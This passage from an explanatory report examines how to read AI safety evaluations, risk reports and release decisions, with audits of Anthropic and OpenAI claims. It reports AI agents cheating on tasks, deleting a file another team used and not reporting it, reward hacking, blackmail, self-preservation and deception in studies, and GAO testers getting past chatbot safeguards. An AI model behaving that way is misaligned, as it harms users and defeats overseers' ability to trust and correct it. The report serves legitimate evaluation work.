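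| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that only fitted the training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score it) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
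| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible", which means that there is some evidence for the risk and that the evidence has serious limitations. They state repeatedly that the label isn't a probability, though a reader could easily take it to mean "unlikely". A property that nearly every model has would get the same label as a rare one if the studies of both were equally weak.

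The label doesn't measure the amount of evidence either. Strategic deception has seven assessments and goal misgeneralisation has one, yet both are "weakly plausible", because the label depends mainly on the best evidence available and more evidence of the same quality doesn't change it.

None of the 25 assessments was rated "reasonable" for external validity, which concerns whether results hold outside the test. Twenty-four were rated "proceed with caution" and one "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to do much better for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should let a model escape onto the internet to find out whether it can survive there. Realistic evidence is therefore lacking partly because researchers are careful, and readers shouldn't count its absence as evidence of safety.

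The blackmail study appears under three properties and is "weakly plausible" evidence for each. Uuk and colleagues note that harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, and that models sometimes justified it by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival. The three raters all gave different answers on only one of the 75 separate ratings, which concerned whether the blackmail study measures strategic deception. One chose "reasonable", one "caution" and one "insufficient".

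The raters were unanimous on 60% of the ratings. One standard measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, while another, designed for cases where most ratings fall in one category, was 0.67. The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Most of the "weakly plausible" properties become "speculative" under a stricter reading, and agency and strategic deception become "highly plausible" under a more generous one.

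All of this concerns models released by mid-2025. The verdict on situational awareness already looks out of date, because Anthropic has found that recognising a test affected its recent models' choices in a large share of audits. Uuk and colleagues expected their verdicts to change as models improved, and described them as a baseline for monitoring rather than a limit on the risk.

### Cheating in 25 scenarios

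On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

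For each of 25 scenarios, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheated, then averages those shares. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

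A reader can safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated much more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. Each of the 25 scenarios can add at most four percentage points to the average, so Gemini must have cheated in at least 16 of them to score 62.8%. Small differences in score are much weaker evidence that one model cheats more than another. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 1.1%, and a few runs of a single scenario could account for the gap between it and Astra.

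An average of about 4% could come from a model that occasionally cheats in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. The average would badly mislead a customer whose work resembles that one scenario. Averaging also gives every scenario the same weight, however rare it is in customers' work, so 0.8% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats its users.

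Such rates can change greatly with the wording of the instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked the earlier GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of its ability, with a chess program available. The model used the program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a change that large. Whether the model cheated in the first 20 games depends on how one reads the original instructions.

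How likely an agent is to cheat also depends on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A business that runs agents in large groups could therefore see far more cheating than a test of the same agents working alone would suggest.

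The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about situations with higher stakes. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a rate of cheating on ordinary tasks can't confirm it. That would require testing the same models in both kinds of situation to see whether those that cheat more on ordinary tasks also do more harm when the stakes are higher.

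### Four covert tests of chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported a different sort of demonstration in November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how investigators posed as members of the public that spring and tried to get help planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two of the platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to one about damage to the electricity grid. Safeguards responded on all four platforms, but the investigators got round them with common techniques, and within 12 hours each platform had produced information that GAO judged viable for an attack.

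ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform once and didn't disclose which platform produced which result. One success per platform supports the claim that such misuse is possible, but it is strong evidence only against very low success rates. If fewer than 5% of such attempts would succeed on a platform, a single test would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding. Readers also can't use the results to rank the companies, all of which told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

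The failure rate also depends on whether one counts responses or whole tests. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO counted whole tests, and every test succeeded. Both counts can be right, but an attacker needs only one useful conversation.

According to Brinsa, GAO called information "viable" if someone could probably carry out plans made with it, which doesn't mean an attack would succeed. GAO also acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said that the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That is a claim about uplift, and it needs a comparison with people working without AI, but all four of GAO's tests used a chatbot.

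*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) makes a fair existence claim in its headline because it uses the word "can". A GAO director went further, telling reporters that misuse of the technology was a "growing risk". The risk may well be growing, but four tests from one spring can't show that it is.

### Acting on a single demonstration

Sometimes people only need to know whether a harm's probability is above a certain threshold to decide whether to guard against it. Suppose a company can spend £1 million a year on a control that halves the chance of an accident costing £10 billion. The control is worth buying if the accident has more than a one in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

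Demonstrating that a model is capable of misbehaviour can raise the estimated risk of an accident enough to justify paying for a control. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is capable of the behaviour that would cause an accident, and that a capable model would have a 1% chance of causing it in any year. The overall chance is one in 10,000 a year, which is too low for the control to be worth the money. If a tester then demonstrates the behaviour, the model is almost certainly capable of it, and the overall chance rises to about one in 100 a year. The company now has a good reason to buy the control, even though it still hasn't measured how often the behaviour occurs.

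The second 1% is a guess, and the details of the demonstration should affect it. If the behaviour appeared only after testers had removed every alternative, the company might reasonably put the yearly chance of an accident at one in 100,000, and then the control wouldn't be worth buying. So the criticisms by Summerfield and colleagues matter even to someone who cares mainly about the worst case.

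Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't accept weaker evidence of scheming just because the consequences could be catastrophic. They warn that doing so leads to groupthink, and that work which isn't credible damages the whole field. Uuk and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to delay protection against irreversible harm. The two positions can be reconciled. Severe consequences are a good reason to act at a lower probability, but they don't make the probability higher, so a researcher can call the evidence for scheming weak and still recommend preparing for it.

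Nobody can guard against every imaginable harm, so how much preparation is justified depends on the money and effort it takes. Uuk and colleagues mostly recommend better evidence, including more realistic tests, independent evaluators and systems for reporting incidents. For the blackmail scenario, a business could stop its email agent from reading private messages it doesn't need, and have a person approve unusual messages before they go out. Anthropic's study is enough to justify these measures because they are inexpensive and easy to reverse. Giving up email agents would be much more disruptive, so a business considering it would need some idea of how often they misbehave.

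## From a result to a release decision

To decide whether to release a model, an AI developer needs more than an evaluation result. It also needs an account of how the model could cause harm, a justified threshold, working safeguards, a description of where people will use the model, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The decision requires more evidence than a business needs to restrict its email agent, because strangers will bear much of the risk and the developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. The business can act without knowing how often agents blackmail people, and it can lift the restriction later if the worry proves unfounded.

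### What a developer has to add

Suppose the company with the 40 biology tasks worries about novices who can get into a laboratory and want to make a known pathogen. Developers usually call such an account a threat model. The company guesses that 100 of these people try each year and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI. It can then write:

extra attacks per year = attempts × success rate without AI × proportional increase from the model × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

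If the model's full help would double the success rate, the proportional increase is 1. If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get that help, we expect 100 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 extra attacks per year, or one per century.

The biology tasks bear only on the third number, and a safeguard evaluation bears on the fourth. The first two come from history, intelligence work and guesswork. A tenfold error in either of those produces a tenfold error in the company's answer.

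The same equation can justify a threshold, which would be arbitrary without reasoning of this kind. If the company will accept at most one extra attack in 200 years (0.005 a year), and its safeguards stop 90% of attempts, it can tolerate a model that raises the success rate by up to half. The model that doubles the success rate is therefore too dangerous to release until the safeguards stop 95% of attempts. The company then has to find out what test score corresponds to the largest increase it can tolerate.

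The deployment setting can change the answer even if the model stays the same. Suppose ten of the 100 people can reach the model through a business platform that lacks the filters. They add 0.01 attacks a year, and the other 90 add 0.009, so the total nearly doubles. Developers can also reduce risk by limiting who can use the model. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what it could do. A result that supports release to a few vetted companies may not support release to everyone.

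Whether one extra attack in 200 years is acceptable depends on how many people an attack would kill, what good the model does, who gets to decide, and what the risk is compared with. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic weighed both absolute risk (how much harm the model could contribute to) and marginal risk (how much it adds to what other products already make possible), as the blogger Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help, withholding this one prevents very little. This argument is fair for one company, but if five companies rely on it, each can truthfully call its own contribution negligible while the public bears the full risk.

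### Safety cases

Engineers call the written form of this argument a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence defines it, roughly, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case resembles Kane's interpretation/use argument, except that its last claim is always about safety in a particular setting. A system card can list dozens of results without an explanation of how they support a release decision.

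In its August risk report, Anthropic used eight numbered claims to make an argument of roughly this form about misalignment, the possibility that a model has aims its developers didn't intend. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how much harm known misalignment would do and whether the company's protections would limit the damage. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Most developers leave that assumption unstated. Because Anthropic stated it, a critic who thinks of a missing route to harm can tell exactly which claim to dispute.

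Numbered claims also let readers check how the parts combine. Claim 3, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four sub-claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". A conclusion stronger than any of its supports can be justified if the four lines of evidence are independent enough. If a reader starts with a 20% chance that a model has such a problem, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring when the problem is absent as when it is present, four independent reassuring lines cut the chance to about 0.3%. But if one thing could spoil all four, such as the model recognising tests, they count as one line, and the chance falls only to about 8%.

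An obvious weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually know what conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI company with a release date faces a similar temptation to assume that its model is safe.

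A safety argument can also be inadequate when its conclusion is true. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

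METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. This matters for release decisions because they are made before the later evidence exists.

### Which version the testers tested

A model can fail to give dangerous help because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because a filter blocks the answer. Results for the model with and without its safeguards therefore support different claims.

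| What the testers tested | A reassuring result supports | A worrying result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | It gives little help even to someone who gets round the safeguards, if elicitation was good | Safety now depends on the safeguards |
| The model with safeguards | Inability, safeguards or both stopped these attempts | The protections fail against these attempts |
| An earlier version | Little about the new version, until someone shows that the two are alike | The new version can probably do it too, unless the developer has acted |

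*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) compares the results developers reported from before and after mitigation, the addition of safety measures. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not define the term or give results for the finished products. Google reported only results from after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

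Bowen and colleagues ran a small test to show why both knowledge and compliance matter. They couldn't get models without safeguards, so they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two models look alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied less than 15% of the time, but they knew less chemistry, so an attacker who got past their refusals would have gained less.

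Bowen and colleagues set thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and stressed that both were arbitrary. The risk implied by a compliance rate depends on the threat model. Suppose a model complies with 15% of requests and an attacker needs answers to ten different questions. The attacker has almost no chance of getting all ten with one try at each, but about a 67% chance with 20 independent tries at each.

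The companies replaced all of those models long ago, and they now rely on safeguards far more. Results with and without safeguards have also become easier to find. Amazon's uplift study compared a model before and after new protections, AISI states when it has switched safeguards off, and Anthropic gave attack success rates for its models with and without Auto Mode's protections. But there is no common practice, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across companies.

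The GovAI report recommends assessing safeguards for each major way a company offers a model, instead of once per model, because different customers may get different protections. It also recommends that companies publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. A filter that blocked every question about biology would get a perfect score against attackers but be useless to biologists, who would then ask for an exemption.

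A result can also become out of date when a developer releases a new model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's February argument covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. By contrast, an earlier Anthropic report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage and, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), extended the argument to future models within a specified scope.

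Both approaches are better than leaving the reader to guess, but "less capable" is hard to apply because a new model might score lower than Opus 4.6 on most tests and higher on the one that matters for a particular threat. A developer could avoid this problem by listing the changes that would invalidate the claim, such as a higher score on a named test, further training, new tools or a weaker filter. A newly published jailbreak can also make the evidence out of date, even if the model hasn't changed.

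### Releasing a model when a danger can't be ruled out

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without determining whether the model had passed the threshold for them. It did so because it lacked evidence that the model would be safe without them, whereas it would normally have required evidence of danger before adding such expensive protections.

This decision is not a finding that Claude can help people build biological weapons, because "cannot rule out" covers a wide range of probabilities. If a company adds protections unless the chance that a model has the capability is below 5%, it will treat a model with a 6% chance the same as one with a 90% chance. Across many models with a 6% chance, about 94% of those protected wouldn't have the capability.

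The loss of reassuring test results should raise a reader's estimate of the danger, even though nobody demonstrated the capability. It is therefore also wrong to read the announcement as mere caution by a company that found nothing. A rival that made no such announcement does not necessarily have a safer model, because its model may be just as capable and its tests too weak to raise a doubt.

"Cannot rule out" can also become a permanent answer. Once a company has added the protections, it has little reason to pay for an expensive study of whether the model has the capability, and it can't rule out the capability for any stronger successor either. Such a study would help researchers whose work the filters block, and a government deciding whether to require the same protections of every company.

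A "cannot rule out" decision also makes the case for release depend entirely on safeguards, so any gap in them matters more. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an 11-month gap and that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. Even so, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that no risk rating rose above "low". The 133 million unfiltered conversations show that the February verdict relied on a protection that was missing from part of the company's own operations, but not that anyone sought or got help with a weapon. Testing the classifiers more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed the gap, because they weren't running on those conversations.

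### Whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and METR publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. The threshold concerns the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them. Under the policy, as described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company does "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which its models improve. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

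The August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and the overall risk from automated research at "low". News coverage, such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), repeated that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report that METR had access to was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

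METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

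So the August statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it conveyed the evidence poorly. A reader told "less than a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and conclude that there was plenty of time. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so the evidence supported saying that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but not saying confidently which side it was on.

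METR published its own estimate the same day. Most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them. On one index of benchmark scores, the factor was about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

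ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) states in its summary line that Anthropic "is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year", leaving out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's "less than 2" errs in the opposite direction, and both present an uncertain estimate as definite.

Even a true doubling of the pace of progress wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the policy uses different baselines from METR's. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on some index in METR's earlier period and gain 20 now. METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for 80% of that increase, so without AI they would gain 12. The policy compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and 20 is only 1.67 times 12. It also compares the current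 pace with the fastest extended progress Anthropic achieved without such help, which may have been faster than METR's average.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret a policy, so more benchmark runs wouldn't resolve it.

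People can also confuse the rate of progress with the productivity of researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains how this could fit with only a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power contribute equally to progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (1 + 1 becomes 3 + 1). If the rate of algorithmic progress increases with the square root of both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, tripling it takes nine times the labour. The staff's figure is therefore compatible with a doubling, but it is weak evidence for one because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

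On 10 November Anthropic changed its position, writing in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, had said that Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

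It is reasonable to let a forecast trigger a threshold, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that in the past it had identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But readers can't check a forecast without seeing its basis, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Zinner reports that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public unable to evaluate Anthropic's determination.

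The determination supports the claim that Anthropic expects AI to double its rate of progress, but not that AI has already done so or that any released model is dangerous. It also doesn't require Anthropic to stop releasing models. The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical development work, using AI to look for threats from insiders (human or AI), and assessing alignment systematically. The policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

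Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The stated purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Pausing release is a sensible response to threats from the public's use of a model, but it does much less about the threat from automated research, which comes from models working inside the company. Staff can use a model that is never released to customers, so the most important decision for this threat is whether to deploy the model internally.

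### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

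Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the European market. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. For its most capable models, it must usually also update the report at least every six months.

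The Code therefore requires most of what a safety case contains, including an expiry condition. Signatories send the full report to the regulator, but they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a journalist or customer may never see the reasoning.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their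 own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" statement is a useful test of that exemption. A critic could argue that it misled readers about the company's position under its own framework, because the private version called a factor above two plausible. Anthropic could reply that its central estimate was below two and that most of METR's relevant researchers also leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's criticism doesn't establish a violation, and neither does Anthropic's change of position in November, because a forecast can change for good reasons.

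The Act also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They may redact trade secrets from the documents the Act requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

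## Auditing published results against their claims

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but found the report's evidence inadequate. Auditors of published claims look for this kind of gap. They need only judge whether a developer's published evidence supports its claim as written, not whether the model is safe.

### Five steps for grading a claim

No organisation has adopted the following procedure as a standard. It combines methods developed for other purposes: Kane's practice of writing out every inference, the TRACE audit's use of exact quotation and restricted claims, and the three-level ratings that Uuk and colleagues gave to studies of loss of control.

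1. Quote the claim word for word, with the date and version of the document. If the sentence makes two assertions, audit them separately.

2. Find the result that the claim rests on. Record which version of the model the testers used, the tasks, the number of runs, the tools and the safeguards. If the developer cites no result, the claim is unsupported and the audit ends here.

3. Name each link between the result and the claim. The six steps from a run to a decision work as a checklist, though most claims need only some of them.

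4. List the evidence for each link, and any evidence against it. The second kind may be in a different part of the same document.

5. Grade the claim by its weakest link. It is supported if every link it needs has adequate evidence. It is supported only if narrowed when some links fail but a more limited claim survives, and the auditor then writes out that limited claim. Otherwise it is unsupported.

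An auditor can make almost any claim pass by narrowing it until it only repeats the result. The narrowed version therefore has to give readers some information about the property or risk in the original. In the invented example, narrowing "below the threshold" to fit the result leaves only the 40 failures, so the claim is unsupported, though it may still be true.

The date matters in the first step because developers revise their system cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it revised the alignment section to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An auditor working from the original text would have criticised OpenAI for omitting a warning that the revised card contains.

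### A claim about Astra and biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes a High level of dangerous biological capability, at which a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, from a Critical level, at which it could help an expert make a new one. OpenAI describes its safeguards for the Critical level as preparation for future models, so it evidently treats Astra as below that level.

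One test concerns SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The claim to audit is OpenAI's statement that "low performance on this task may indicate limited Critical capabilities."

The result comes from unpublished laboratory measurements of 411 versions of SHP2, each with a single change. Astra received the measurements for about half and predicted the rest. Its score is the average R² across three sets of measurements, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trained not to refuse requests, scored 0.35, both below the provisional threshold of 0.60.

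The step from predictions to a score is sound. With about 205 versions to predict, the sampling margin of error is roughly ±0.1, treating R² as a squared correlation. Astra's score is about twice that margin from the threshold.

The link from the score to skill at dangerous design is weaker. OpenAI reasons that someone who can predict how changes affect a protein needs less trial and error to design one. It also says the test is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on the test would presumably do worse at design. But an expert might not need Astra's predictions, because they could use specialised software for those and ask Astra for help with everything else, or make many variants and test them in a laboratory. OpenAI could check the link by giving the test to protein engineers who already do this kind of design. If they also scored 0.40, readers could conclude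 little from a low score about whether a model could help.

Refusals can't explain the low score, because the version that doesn't refuse did no better. However, there is some evidence against inferring inability from the low score. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, also examined Astra before release. OpenAI reports that two versions of Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested to generate "designable" proteins (roughly, structures that a real protein could fold into) within the time and computing power allowed. That is a different task, and success at it doesn't show Critical capability, but it is a reason to hesitate before concluding from SHP2 that Astra is poor at protein design in general.

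A low score can be misleading, as a test that OpenAI has since retired shows. Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins in each set would bind to a target, and it scored 0.0%. Each set had exactly one right answer, though Astra wasn't told so. Picking one candidate at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so a score of zero can't simply measure how much Astra knows about binding. It may have named several candidates or none. OpenAI retired the test partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of right answers from a variable name that included "single_true".

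The last inference is from the score to the label "Critical". OpenAI set the threshold of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that doing so is difficult. Expert opinion is a reasonable starting point when there are no measurements, but it doesn't establish that a model becomes useful to an expert attacker at around 0.60 rather than 0.45.

Astra also missed the thresholds on three other biology tests for the Critical level. It came closest in predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Four low scores are better evidence than one, but all four tests use prediction as a stand-in for design, so they could all mislead readers for the same reason.

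| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scored below the provisional threshold on the SHP2 test | Supported | The gap is about twice the margin of error |
| The low score may indicate limited Critical capabilities | Supported only if narrowed | The links to dangerous design and to the threshold rest mainly on judgement |
| Astra lacks Critical biological capabilities | Unsupported by this test alone | An expert working with Astra might not need these predictions |

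A narrower version of the middle claim might read: "Working alone, Astra predicts the effects of single changes to SHP2 less accurately than we would expect of a model with Critical capabilities. We based that expectation on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts."

OpenAI had already done much of this work. It published the threshold, explained how it was chosen, said that SHP2 is not itself a threat, and used the word "may". An auditor can find the weak points this quickly only when the developer has described them.

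### When auditors disagree

One auditor could reasonably object to the middle grade because "may indicate" is such a weak claim that a low score on almost any relevant test would support it. Another could reply that readers will remember "limited Critical capabilities" and forget "may". Both would be following the procedure, so auditors need to agree beforehand on how to treat hedged claims. They should also grade separately before discussing the result, and publish those first grades, because a consensus grade doesn't show how much they first disagreed.

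The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two auditors give the same grade to 80 of 100 claims. If each uses the three grades equally often, they would agree on a third of the claims by chance, and kappa is 0.70. If each grades 80% of the claims as unsupported and 10% as each of the others, they would agree on 66% by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), and kappa is 0.41. The auditors agreed equally often in both cases, so a reader needs the counts of each grade as well as kappa.

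Raters tend to agree more about what a document contains than about whether it is good enough. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers classify 730 recommendations from papers about AI evaluation. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.865 and 0.895 for questions that allowed one answer. Uuk and colleagues' three raters, who judged the validity of studies, were unanimous only 60% of the time. These are different measures of different tasks, but the contrast is unsurprising. Two auditors can check whether a system card gives the number of experts surveyed, but whether 14 is enough is a matter of judgement that more careful reading won't settle. An audit is therefore more useful if it identifies the link that the auditors disagree about, because readers can then make up their own minds.

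### One claim that needed two grades

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning both finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Sceptics called this hype, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches a separate conclusion about each skill.

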